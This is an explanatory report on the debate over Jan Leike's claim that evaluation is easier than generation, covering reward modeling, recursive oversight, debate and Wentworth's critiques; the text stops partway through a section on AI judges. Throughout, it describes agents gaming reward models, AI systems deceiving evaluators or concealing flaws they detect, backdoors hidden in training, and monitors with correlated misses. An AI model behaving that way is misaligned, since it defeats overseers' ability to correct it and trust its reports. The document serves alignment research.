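# Jan Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation, and its critics

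## The claim and the training method that depends on it

"Evaluation is easier than generation" is a claim from alignment research about how people can supervise AI systems. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Generation means producing a piece of work, such as a proof, a program or a research paper, and evaluation means judging how good it is. The claim's best-known advocate, Jan Leike, worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI before joining Anthropic in May 2024, according to MDWiki's *Jan Leike*. Leike has argued since 2018 that for many tasks people can judge an outcome more easily than they could produce it, and can therefore train AI systems to do work they could not do themselves.

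Developers shape AI systems partly through human feedback. If people could judge only work they could do themselves, that feedback would lose its value at about the point where the systems overtook them. Critics of Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation, including the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argue that it fails on the tasks where it matters most, and that using AI to supervise AI makes failures harder to notice.

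### Reward modeling

The claim began as an assumption behind a training method. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) addresses a problem in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect more numerical rewards. A game's score can provide these rewards, but tasks such as answering email or running a business have no built-in score, because the goal exists only in the intentions of the person who wants the work done.

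Training can go badly wrong when the reward only approximates the goal. In an interview for Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike described an agent that OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game. The game gave points for passing over buoys, and the agent found a lagoon where the buoys kept reappearing and circled there without finishing the race. Leike compared this with move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. No human would have done either, and only the goal of the task shows that the move was brilliant and the circling useless.

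Reward modeling gets the goal from the user's judgements. The agent tries the task, and the user gives feedback on some of its attempts, for instance by picking the better of two. A second program, the reward model, learns from this feedback to predict how the user would judge attempts they have not seen. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent on the reward model's scores. As the agent's behaviour changes, the user judges some of the new attempts, and the reward model learns from those judgements too. When applied to language models, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

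With reward modeling, the user never has to work out how to do the task. Leike said in the interview that he could tell from a video whether an agent had done a backflip, though he could not do one himself. In a game of Go, the learning algorithm has to discover which of the many earlier moves led to the win. Training by demonstration needs a user who can already perform the task well, and even a perfect imitator only matches the demonstrator.

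The user also doesn't have to judge everything. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, reported that training InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, took about 50,000 human comparisons for about 300,000 training episodes. The reward model supplied the remaining judgments.

The drawback of that saving is that the reward model is an estimate, and the agent learns whatever scores well on it. The Atari game Hero gives points for shooting spiders. One agent learned to stand close to a spider, start firing and then turn away, so that the shot missed. The reward model scored this as a hit about to happen, so the agent did it repeatedly. Leike's remedy was to keep a person in the loop to spot the trick and mark it down. This works in Hero because anyone can see that the spider is still alive, but on harder tasks it requires someone who can recognise the trick.

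### The two assumptions

Leike and Krueger's paper depends on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. In support, Leike and colleagues pointed out that models given enough labelled examples had already learned concepts nobody can define precisely, such as what makes a picture a cat and not a dog. The second is that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". Either assumption can fail while the other holds, since a reward model might copy a user's mistaken judgements perfectly or generalise badly from good ones. The dispute over Leike's claim is mostly about the quality of the user's judgements.

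"Easier" has several meanings in the paper. It can mean that a task takes less labour or effort, that it needs fewer insights, or that it is less difficult by something like the formal measures used in computational complexity theory. Leike and colleagues did not choose among these meanings, and a task can be easier in one sense but not in another. A reviewer may spend an afternoon on a paper that took months to write, which is far less labour, and still miss its central error because they lack one insight.

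They also named an exception, yes-or-no questions. Producing one of two possible answers takes no effort, while judging whether "yes" is correct requires answering the question. They argued that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because judging an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one. This works only when a correct answer has an explanation the user can follow and a wrong answer does not have one that looks just as good.

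The 2018 paper made the claim only for "many tasks" and warned that success was not guaranteed. By December 2022, Leike was calling the asymmetry "a very general principle that holds across many domains" and extending it to alignment research.

### Recursive reward modeling

Some outcomes are too hard for a user to evaluate unaided. Leike and colleagues mentioned machine code, corporate computer networks, the internal activations of a neural network, and the effects of a new gene in an ecosystem, which appear only later. For these cases they proposed recursive reward modeling, which uses reward modeling to train agents that help the user with the evaluation.

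The procedure starts with an agent A₁, whose task is simple enough for the user to judge alone. A₁ then helps the user judge a more capable agent, A₂, and in general Aₖ₋₁ helps the user judge Aₖ. It might summarise a large body of data, supply background information, solve a sub-problem that the user has separated out, or interpret the internal workings of Aₖ. Aₖ learns to do the task, while Aₖ₋₁ learns to help the user judge how well Aₖ does it. In practice, developers might train all the agents together, and the agents might even be copies of one model in different roles.

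The paper's main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. With plain reward modeling, the user would have to read a whole novel for every judgement. So the user first trains agents to help with smaller jobs, such as summarising the plot, checking spelling and grammar, tracing how the characters develop, and assessing the flow of the prose. The user then reads their reports on each draft and gives the reward model a verdict as feedback. Leike and colleagues called each of these jobs strictly simpler than writing a novel, because each covers one aspect and takes much less text; most educated people could do them. But someone still has to compare plot summaries with actual books before relying on them, and a novel can be dull for a reason that none of the reports covers.

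In the 2019 interview, Leike explained how a user would set up such a system for an agent that designs computer chips. No expert could take in the whole design, but an expert can list what matters, such as speed and heat. Each item becomes a job for a helper, which might run a benchmark or write a report on the chip's thermal properties. If that report is too hard to judge, the user splits its evaluation in the same way, and keeps splitting until a person can judge every job at the bottom directly. Training then runs from the bottom up. Since nobody could consult this whole tree of people and helpers for every action, a single reward model learns to predict the evaluation it would produce, and the chip designer trains on that prediction.

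At the time the recursive part was only an idea, but language models later made a simple form of it practical. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike imagined one model writing an entire code base and another pointing out possible bugs. People are bad at finding bugs, but he expected that checking whether a suspected bug was real would be much easier than finding it.

Leike and colleagues also compared the method with logical formulas, a comparison they took from Geoffrey Irving and colleagues. Plain reward modeling resembles the formula ∃x φ(x), "there is an x that passes the test φ", where the agent proposes x and the user applies the test. One layer of help turns this into ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), "there is an x that passes the test whatever y is". Leike gave a concrete example in the discussion under Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), a post that announced the paper on the forum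 LessWrong. One agent proposes a plan x, and a helper replies with y, the largest weakness it can find in the plan. The user decides whether y really is a weakness and how serious it is, then passes or fails the plan, without having to think of objections. The planner wins if the plan passes and the helper wins if it fails, so the planner does best with a plan that would pass whatever objection the helper raised.

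With no helper and a quick test, the setup corresponds to the class NP, whose problems have solutions that are easy to check. Each further layer adds another alternation between "there is" and "for all". Mathematicians can write nearly every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternations, and Leike and colleagues took this as a sign that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks.

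The comparison assumes perfect players. "For all y" means that no fatal weakness exists, but a real helper can report only the worst weakness it finds. If it misses a fatal one, a bad plan passes and the reward model learns to favour similar plans. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, called the analogy loose because training does not really find the best action at each step.

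### What the recursion needs

Each helper's task must be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge. Otherwise the user needs a helper as capable as the agent under evaluation, and the hierarchy is no use. The method therefore depends directly on the claim that evaluation is easier than generation.

The breakdown of the evaluation must also leave nothing out. If no report covers some aspect of the work, the agent may change that aspect in whatever way raises its score on the others. Leike and colleagues suggested training one agent to propose breakdowns and another to point out what they omit. In the interview, Leike said this was far in the future. He expected human experts to write the breakdowns by hand at first, which might be enough for three to five layers of recursion.

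The method needs people to judge something with confidence at its lowest level, and Leike doubted that this is possible in every subject. His example was moral philosophy. A reader can say whether a book on ethics is novel or interesting, but Leike did not know how to judge whether it had changed the reader's values in the right direction.

Finally, errors must not build up from layer to layer. A slightly mistaken helper leads the user to give slightly mistaken feedback. That feedback trains the next agent, which then helps to judge the one after it. Training might reduce these errors, for example by using several helpers at once or by training agents to look for errors. If the errors stay within bounds, the case for the method resembles a proof by induction: the first agent is aligned, and each aligned agent helps to produce an aligned successor, so all the agents are aligned. Leike and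 colleagues left open whether the errors stay within bounds, and a year later Leike said that his team had done little work on the question.

Another LessWrong commenter, Wei Dai, argued that people judge reliably only in a limited range of situations, and that a very capable AI system could change their surroundings until they were outside that range. Leike agreed that this problem was important but said it was outside the scope of the paper, which was about aligning a single agent with a single user. Wei Dai did not accept this division, arguing that it is hard to say what alignment with a user means when the user's own judgement may fail.

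### The relation to iterated amplification

Wei Dai also asked whether the proposal was new, since Christiano had already described applying reward modeling recursively. Christiano's general scheme, iterated amplification, alternates between two steps. Amplification makes an agent more capable, usually by splitting a task into pieces and having the agent work on each piece. Distillation trains a new, faster agent to match the result. Leike answered that he was "not entirely sure" how the two agendas related. His team had instead understood amplification to mean training a model to imitate an expert's reasoning. Christiano replied that recursive reward modeling fits his framework and that, as he understood it, the DeepMind team had arrived at it mostly independently.

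So recursive reward modeling is one kind of iterated amplification in the broad sense, but it differs from the imitation-based kind that many people mean by the term. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* illustrates imitation with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert would ask for the population, the number of pineapples an average Dane eats in a year and how long pineapples stay in storage, then combine the answers. The model learns to imitate both steps. In recursive reward modeling, the agent may reach its estimate in any way, and people break down only the task of evaluating it.

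According to the paper, imitation should make the system's reasoning easier to inspect and trust. However, imitation's performance depends on the quality of the expert's reasoning, and it benefits little from any gap between evaluation and generation. Leike repeated this last point in 2022, when critics applied objections to the imitation version to his own version. Recursive reward modeling can use the gap, so it would also suffer more if the gap did not exist.

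### Unaided and assisted evaluation

The phrase "evaluation is easier than generation" covers two claims, one much stronger than the other. Leike separated them in 2022 in connection with his *A minimal viable product for alignment*, which proposed building an AI system just aligned enough to speed up alignment research. Commenters on LessWrong objected that a system trained to produce promising proposals would learn to produce proposals that fool the reviewer.

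Leike replied that they were discussing a strong version of the claim: that people can tell all good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. Rejecting good proposals does less harm, because the system can always generate more. If the strong version were true, he wrote, plain reward modeling should be enough for the purpose. He thought it was unlikely to be true, but he was not certain it would be false for the first systems able to do useful alignment research.

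The version Leike defended is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. In December 2022 he put it slightly differently, saying that assisted people have the advantage over "similarly smart AI generators". This wording is closer to what recursive reward modeling requires, because in training the assisted person has to judge an AI system's work.

An experiment in which unaided reviewers miss serious flaws therefore counts against the strong version but not the assisted one. But the assisted version only compares evaluation with generation, so it can be true even if people aren't good enough at either. People with AI help might judge proposals better than anyone can write them and still approve some bad ones, and training would then reward the system for each bad proposal they approved.

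Leike does not expect even assisted evaluation to work without limit. In 2022 he wrote that recursive reward modeling "won't scale indefinitely" and needs to scale only far enough for people to supervise a large share of alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he noted that people could still read and understand what AI models produced, and that many current methods would not work the same way once people could no longer do so.

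## When judging work is easier than doing it

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argued that evaluation is generally easier than generation, using examples from formal problems, sports and games, consumer products, jobs and academic research. Formal problems are the only one of these areas with a precise theory of the difference.

### Formal problems

Computer scientists put a problem in the class P if a program can solve it quickly, and in NP if a program can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A standard example of a problem in NP is satisfiability, where the task is to find values (true or false) for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula.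 Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Leike added that the known algorithms for satisfiability, proof search and similar problems fit this pattern.

The gap turned out to be smaller in theory than most researchers had assumed. According to the exponential-time hypothesis, the time needed to solve a basic version of satisfiability must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed multiple of n, the number of variables. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the hypothesis false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the model found an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Its running time still outgrows every fixed power of n, so P versus NP remains open. The gap hasn't changed in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's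 claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

In the same week, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus. OpenAI's model produced the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean was ready the next day, as 张 (2026) reported in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so a computer can now check this one without any mathematical insight, although mathematicians had failed to find a proof for 35 years.

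This shows the asymmetry only where a formal checker exists, and even there people still have to do some of the judging. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. Szeider did this for the exponential-time result and found the statement correct. Doing it for hundreds of results is a much bigger job. OpenAI had released 372 results earlier that month, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

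Experts may also trust a proof before they understand it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that an AI proof extending Yuen's own 2016 theorem was correct because a formal version in Lean reportedly existed, but expected to need time to understand it. Without a formal version, experts must also check the proof. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it warned that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review".

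### Problems chosen for being easy to check

Wentworth thinks P versus NP is poor evidence that checking solutions is generally easier than finding them. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), he pointed out that a problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check. The theory therefore supports the much weaker claim that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy.

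His counterexample uses programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. It is easy to write one, such as a program that prints a word and stops. But no program can decide, for every program it might receive, whether that program halts. Running the program doesn't solve this, because one that is still running after a year might stop later.

Several commenters thought the comparison was uneven because the writer needs only one program and can choose an easy one, while the checker must handle any program someone might send. One commenter suggested a fairer comparison, in which the yes-or-no problem is fixed and the checker can use any valid kind of proof. Checking then can't be harder than solving, because the checker could always ignore the proof and solve the problem. But a supervisor who can't solve the problem needs checking to be easier than solving, and the argument only guarantees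 that it is no harder.

Leike's essay includes exceptions to his claim that evaluation is easier than generation. People can write their own signature more easily than anyone can tell whether a signature is genuine. Cryptography depends on a similar gap, since it is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

In many such cases the producer knows something that would make the evaluator's job easy. For example, anyone can make the number 8633 in a few seconds by multiplying the primes 89 and 97. Someone who sees only 8633 and wants to know whether it is a product of two primes has to look for a factor. If they try the primes in order, they find one on the 24th attempt, with 89. But if the producer supplies both factors, the evaluator can confirm the product with one multiplication and confirm that the factors are prime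 with a few short divisions.

The factors are a certificate, which is extra information supplied with an answer to make it easy to check. Halting programs can have certificates too. As the newsletter Computer Things explains, the writer can state that a program halts within N steps, and the checker can run it for N steps to see whether it does.

Certificates work best for claims that something exists, such as a factor or a stopping point. "This program has no security hole" is a claim about every possible input, and often nobody can supply a short certificate for it. One commenter gave the example of a plan that might contain a hidden message. Even if it contains none, that is hard to establish by reading the plan. Many properties that matter for safety are of this kind.

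### Sending work back

The main reply to Wentworth, apparently from Paul Christiano, was that an evaluator doesn't have to judge every case. If someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is only slightly taller, they can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. The evaluator rejects some correct work this way but never has to solve the hard cases.

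For the remaining case, work that looks obviously right but isn't, the commenter relied on the same asymmetry as Leike's example of software bugs. A security hole is hard to find, because the defender has to search everywhere an attacker could have hidden it, but it is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out.

Wentworth answered that the trouble comes from adversaries, who look for cases that will fool the evaluator. He argued that reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The commenter replied that if including an error carried a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. Another participant asked how the process could end. An AI system can keep reporting flaws for people to fix, but at some point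 people have to trust it when it reports no more flaws.

Wentworth also questioned the evidence that flaws are easy to confirm. If some flaws are hard to confirm after someone points them out, people will mostly dismiss the reports and never learn that the flaws were real. So he considered the lack of known examples very weak evidence that such flaws are rare. He cited the unreliability of juries as indirect evidence that ordinary people often can't recognise a mistake that a lawyer has shown them. Another commenter objected that courts may explain the criteria badly, or that jurors may ignore them.

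The first commenter responded that difficulty comes in degrees. Researchers can look for flaws that take one hour to confirm, or ten, or a hundred. They can also look in areas where the truth eventually comes out, such as computer security, where someone who reports a hole and isn't believed can prove it by breaking in. The commenter had looked at entries to a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out.

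For software, this is a good answer to Wentworth, because a successful break-in proves the code is insecure even if the evaluator never followed the argument. It is a weaker answer for work that nobody can test this way. The contest entries also came from people, and an AI system might be much better at hiding flaws.

Leike shares part of this worry. He warned that inputs designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones, and noted that Go programs far stronger than any human lose to simple exploits. He also described a way to plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who had never heard of the technique would see nothing wrong with the training code.

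Another of his exceptions is code that isn't safe to run. If a program might break out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), the reviewer has to judge it only by reading it. Leike thought rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

### Games, jobs and household goods

Leike's other areas have no formal checker. He argued that any sport worth watching must be easy to judge and hard to play well, because spectators have to be able to see who is ahead and the best players have to stand out. But this is the selection effect that Wentworth described, since a game that nobody could follow would have no audience. The asymmetry in games people watch is therefore weak evidence about other tasks.

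Leike's argument from jobs is better. Companies spend far less time evaluating employees than the employees spend working. If those evaluations were worthless, Leike argued, promotions and dismissals would be random, and companies that didn't evaluate employees would outcompete those that did. So the evaluations probably carry some information, though Leike did not claim they are accurate.

In the discussion of his *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth described a case in which a hundred workers each build one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. The product fails at launch. Finding out which parts were faulty would be a large project in itself, so even in hindsight a worker may not know whether they did their job properly.

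Wentworth's post was mainly about consumer products. Leike had written that comparing smartphones is much easier than building a better one, even for vague qualities such as how pleasant a phone is to hold. He made an exception for nutritional supplements, which buyers can't test without a laboratory and which often lack the ingredients on the label. Wentworth thinks most goods are more like the supplements. He wrote that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, he would usually find that it was bad in some way he hadn't noticed and would have paid to fix. Since buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

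Wentworth acknowledged that testing this would be costly, and he presented no survey of products. Some commenters had the opposite experience. One wrote that when they learned more about a popular product, they mostly found clever features they would never have thought of.

A more basic objection was that Wentworth had answered a different claim. Leike and Christiano say that evaluation is easier than generation, and hidden flaws show only that evaluation isn't easy. A buyer can find out whether a chair is comfortable by sitting in it, without knowing how to make one. To refute the comparison, Wentworth would have to show that buyers could more easily make a better chair than notice what was wrong with the one they had.

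I think this objection succeeds against the household examples, but Wentworth had an answer for the cases he cares about most. He argued that checking most of an AI system's properties is not enough if there is even one that people must get right to survive and cannot easily check, such as whether the system is strategically deceiving them. One critic replied that people can detect some forms of deception and could use what they learn to change how they train the system. Both may be right, depending on how much deception escapes detection and how much harm it does.

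Wentworth also argued that for many purchases nobody can write down the test. He could not specify what would make a refrigerator the best one for his long-term values, so even a mathematical proof that he should buy a certain model wouldn't help him, because he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were correct. A commenter observed that this has little to do with P and NP, which concern how much computation a well-defined problem needs. The buyer's problem isn't well defined, so more computing power wouldn't help.

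### The peer-review figures

Leike estimated that an academic paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Yet review committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% for papers rated for a talk or "spotlight". Leike called this "an incredibly high agreement rate" and contrasted it with the 70–80% agreement among the people who compared model outputs for OpenAI.

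The organisers of NeurIPS 2021 sent 882 papers to two separate committees without telling the committees. The two reached different decisions on 203 papers, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, 2021).

Some of the agreement would have happened by chance. Two committees that each accept a share p of papers at random agree on a given paper with probability p² + (1−p)², which is 64.9% at the experiment's acceptance rate of 22.7%. The actual committees agreed about 12 percentage points more often than that, roughly a third of the 35-point gap between chance and perfect agreement.

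The labellers chose between two outputs, so two people choosing at random would agree half the time, as *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) notes for its own two-way comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports agreement of 72.6% among the labellers who produced the training data and 77.3% in a separate group. The table corrects each figure for chance agreement in the same way. The comparison is this report's own calculation from the published numbers, not Leike's.

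| Judgement | Agreement | Expected by chance | Share of the gap above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS: accept or reject | 77.0% | 64.9% | 34% |
| NeurIPS: talk or spotlight, or neither | 94.6% | 94.1% | 8% |
| InstructGPT: training labellers | 72.6% | 50% | 45% |
| InstructGPT: separate group | 77.3% | 50% | 55% |

After the correction, the labellers agree more than the committees do, which reverses Leike's comparison. The 94% figure is the most misleading, because it appears to measure how often both committees agreed on whether a paper belonged in the top category, and nearly every paper fell outside it. One committee in each pair picked 29 papers for that category in total and the other picked 25, with only 3 in common. More than half of the spotlights that either committee chose were papers the other rejected.

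Some of this disagreement is harmless. When Beygelzimer and colleagues set aside decisions the committees had marked as borderline, inconsistent outcomes fell from 23% to 16%. But in other cases one committee found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed, and a supervisor of AI systems would need to catch such errors. The comparison with the labellers is also rough, since the tasks differ and a committee pools several opinions. And agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, because two committees can miss the same error.

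Leike's point about effort still holds, because reviewers learn something about a paper with around a hundredth of the work that went into it. But the experiment doesn't show that they learn enough to recognise the best papers.

### Answers that an AI system cannot justify

Sending work back is a good policy if correct work usually comes with evidence. The hardest case for Leike's claim is an AI system that reaches the right answer but can't show why it is right.

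The obfuscated arguments problem arises in debate, a method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. A dishonest system may be able to make a false argument that its honest opponent cannot refute in any practical amount of time. Leike illustrated this with prime numbers. A quick statistical test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. If the dishonest system claims that the number is prime, and the honest one can win only by naming a factor, the honest system may lose even though it knows the claim is false. Leike didn't think this example was a serious obstacle, because people can learn why the test works and accept its result as evidence.

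He took a second version, based on eliciting latent knowledge, more seriously. This is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has learned when people can't check its answers. Leike described a system that predicts biological processes very well but can't explain its predictions. It designs a drug, and even people with equally capable AI helpers can't tell whether the drug is safe. Human trials would miss side effects that take many years to appear. Evaluation is not easier than generation in this case.

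Leike replied that people can reject such answers. If a system writes code that relies on an unexplained intuition that some number is prime, a helper can point out that the evidence is missing. People would then reject the code, whether the intuition was right or the system was trying to sneak in a bug. If the intuition was right, they lose a good answer and must use slower code or do the task themselves. Leike thought that even a large loss of this kind might be acceptable for alignment research.

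This protects people only when they notice that the evidence is missing, not when a false justification looks complete. A developer under competitive pressure may also not want to discard answers that seem to work. Leike also doubted that the problem was widespread. OpenAI had compared how well its models could recognise flaws in their own answers with how well they pointed those flaws out, and the gap was surprisingly small. But it did not shrink as the models grew, which he found worrying.

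In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras made some theoretical progress on obfuscated arguments. They proposed prover-estimator debate, in which one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The second system only has to give estimates that the first can't show to be wrong, so it no longer has to find the faulty step. They proved that an honest system can win with about as much computation as its opponent, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates. The honest system still needs an argument that it can break into steps, so the method offers little help with a drug whose effects the system can predict but not explain.

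## What happens when AI systems help judge other AI systems

Prover-estimator debate and recursive reward modeling both use AI systems to find problems that people would miss in another system's work. Wentworth thinks this is a mistake. In the post *Godzilla Strategies* (June 2022), he compared such plans to asking Godzilla to stop a bigger monster, Mega-Godzilla, from terrorising Japan. He took the comparison from a comic essay by James Mickens about using unreliable software to correct the errors of unreliable hardware. Wentworth wrote that the mayor of Tokyo should refuse the plan even if its designers can solve every problem the mayor thinks of, because something else will go wrong and the city will then have two monsters in it.

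### Errors that nobody notices

The argument behind the analogy is that every complicated plan meets problems its designers did not foresee, and most projects survive because someone notices and fixes them. But people use AI judges because they can't see the relevant problems themselves, so if a judge misses one, nobody else will catch it. Wentworth applied the same reasoning to an AI system that helps build its successor. If developers had a better way to detect misalignment in the successor, they would already have used it on the first system.

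One commenter disputed this last step. If the first system is aligned but not very capable, and its successor is capable but misaligned, a test that the first system passed could still detect the successor's misalignment.

When pressed, Wentworth made a narrower claim than the analogy suggests. He said that these plans are brittle "by default", and that some other part of the plan has to solve the hard part of alignment. Someone could probably add AI oversight to a plan that already did this and end up with a workable one. For example, very good tools for understanding the inside of a model might make AI oversight safe. But he thought that tools that good would probably also make a plan work without AI oversight, so the oversight would add little.

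Wentworth also exempted AI research assistants from the objection, because a person stays in the loop. Recursive reward modeling keeps a person in the loop too, so it falls partly under this exemption. The objection applies in full only when an AI helper reports no flaw, because the person then has nothing to check.

### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Many commenters replied that engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts all the time. Computers correct errors in their own memory, and data centres keep several copies of each file because drives fail constantly. One commenter argued that if an AI system fails with probability p, and a second system misses the failure with probability q, then the pair fails with probability pq, which is 1% if p and q are both 10%.

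The overseer also needs a role so narrow that its own failure does no damage. Another commenter suggested an overseer that can only switch the other system off. If it misses a problem, people are no worse off than without it, unless having it made them careless.

Wentworth answered that error correction works for data because Claude Shannon and Richard Hamming gave engineers a theory of it. An engineer can prove that a code detects every two-bit error and corrects every one-bit error. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about AI oversight if alignment had an equally solid theory. He added that extra safeguards help only if they can't make failure more likely.

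The off switch is a good reply when one system only monitors another. If the monitor misses a problem, the other system acts as it would have without the monitor. But recursive reward modeling uses the judgements for training, so a missed flaw teaches the system to produce more work with the same flaw. The commenter who proposed the off switch also warned that if developers retrain a system each time the overseer catches it, they may only teach it to avoid being caught.

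Another commenter said that methods from reliability engineering may not carry over because engineers mostly assume that parts fail randomly and independently. Even for hard drives this is only roughly true, since drives from the same batch tend to fail together. An AI system that pursues outcomes people don't want is more like an attacker than a faulty drive, so the better comparison is computer security. Someone else replied that people on LessWrong exaggerate how hard security is, and that partial successes count in security too.

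### Rivals and chains

One commenter gave a different reply, that weaker parties often do well when stronger ones compete for their approval. Competing companies treat customers better than a monopoly does, and politicians treat citizens better when they can lose an election. The commenter also pointed out that a second AI system doesn't have to add to the total power of AI, because developers can run two different systems instead of two copies of one.

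Wentworth answered that people's approval and preferences would soon hardly matter, because AI systems at or somewhat above human level are cheap to copy and he expected them to gain a large advantage over people. He may be right about very capable systems, but Leike's plan is for an earlier period, when developers still decide which systems to train and run.

The reply closest to recursive reward modeling came from a commenter who proposed starting the chain with a system people understand, about as frightening as an ordinary police officer, rather than with a monster. That system would help make a slightly more capable one that still does what the first one wants, and so on. Any system that couldn't see how to make the next one safe could tell people to stop. Wentworth imagined a hundred such steps and thought they would only add places for the plan to fail. The commenter answered that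 there could be many interlinked chains, so that people could survive the failure of a single link.

### Long chains and shared misses

Both sides can be right, depending on how the failures combine. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates of how real systems behave.

If each generation in a chain preserves the intended goal with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the chance that twenty generations all preserve it is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. For Wentworth's hundred steps, it is about 13%.

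Extra judges can make each step safer. If three judges each miss 10% of flaws, and their misses are independent, only 0.1% of flaws get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if half of each judge's misses are flaws that all three miss, perhaps because they learned from the same data, about 5% of flaws get past all three, fifty times as many. Adding more judges that miss those same flaws would not bring this below 5%.

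Suppose each of the twenty generations in the chain has three judges who each miss 2% of failures, and a generation fails only if all three miss. If the misses are independent, the whole chain succeeds 99.98% of the time. If half of each judge's misses are shared, it succeeds about 82% of the time. Three judges do better than one in both cases, as the engineers would expect, but most of the benefit disappears when the judges tend to miss the same failures.

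Wentworth wrote, without giving a measurement, that the failures of AI-based detectors are "extremely highly correlated", even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. His reason was that a change in how a new system thinks could put it outside what all the detectors learned to recognise.

### Critiques that people can check

An early experiment tested whether AI helpers improve human judgement. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, including Leike, trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to critique such summaries. They asked human labellers to find as many flaws in a summary as they could, either alone or with eight critiques from the model.

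With help, the labellers found about 50% more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the summaries the model wrote, compared with 54% without help. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but they also found more serious ones.

The labellers might have accepted bad critiques, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries with a known flaw that was hard to detect. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% with help. The writers of those summaries judged 73% of critiques valid when labellers had no help and 71% when they did.

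These results weaken the premise that people who need AI to notice a problem must also trust the AI about it. Some labellers who would have missed a flaw could recognise it once the model pointed it out. But even with help, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws, and summarising a short text is within human ability. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike called the result surprisingly strong and said it made him much more optimistic about recursive reward modeling. He also suggested two less exciting explanations, that the labellers may not have been very careful or that models that aren't very smart may still be good at noticing random flaws.

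Saunders and colleagues also measured the gap that worried Leike, between the flaws a model can detect and the flaws it states. They had a model write several answers to a question, then chose the best one using the model's score for how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. They also chose a best answer using the model's written critiques, with people judging whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. Choosing by score gave better answers, which suggests that the models could detect some flaws they did not state.

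Leike's team later struggled to produce a clean example of this gap in toy tasks or in programming tasks they made for the purpose, so the gap may have been small in the models of 2022. Still, the gap supports Wentworth's worry about the helper that reports nothing, because such a helper may have detected a flaw and not said so. Since the gap did not clearly shrink with model size, using a bigger model may not solve this problem.

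More encouragingly, although larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. Saunders and colleagues warned that they had no strong reason to think this trend was fundamental, and did not know whether it would hold if developers trained both the writer and the critic with reinforcement learning.

### AI judges working alone

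Later work tested AI judges working without people. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 language models both to solve problems and to judge solutions, on 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judge saw the problem and a proposed solution, but not the right answer. It wrote out its reasoning and decided whether the solution was correct.

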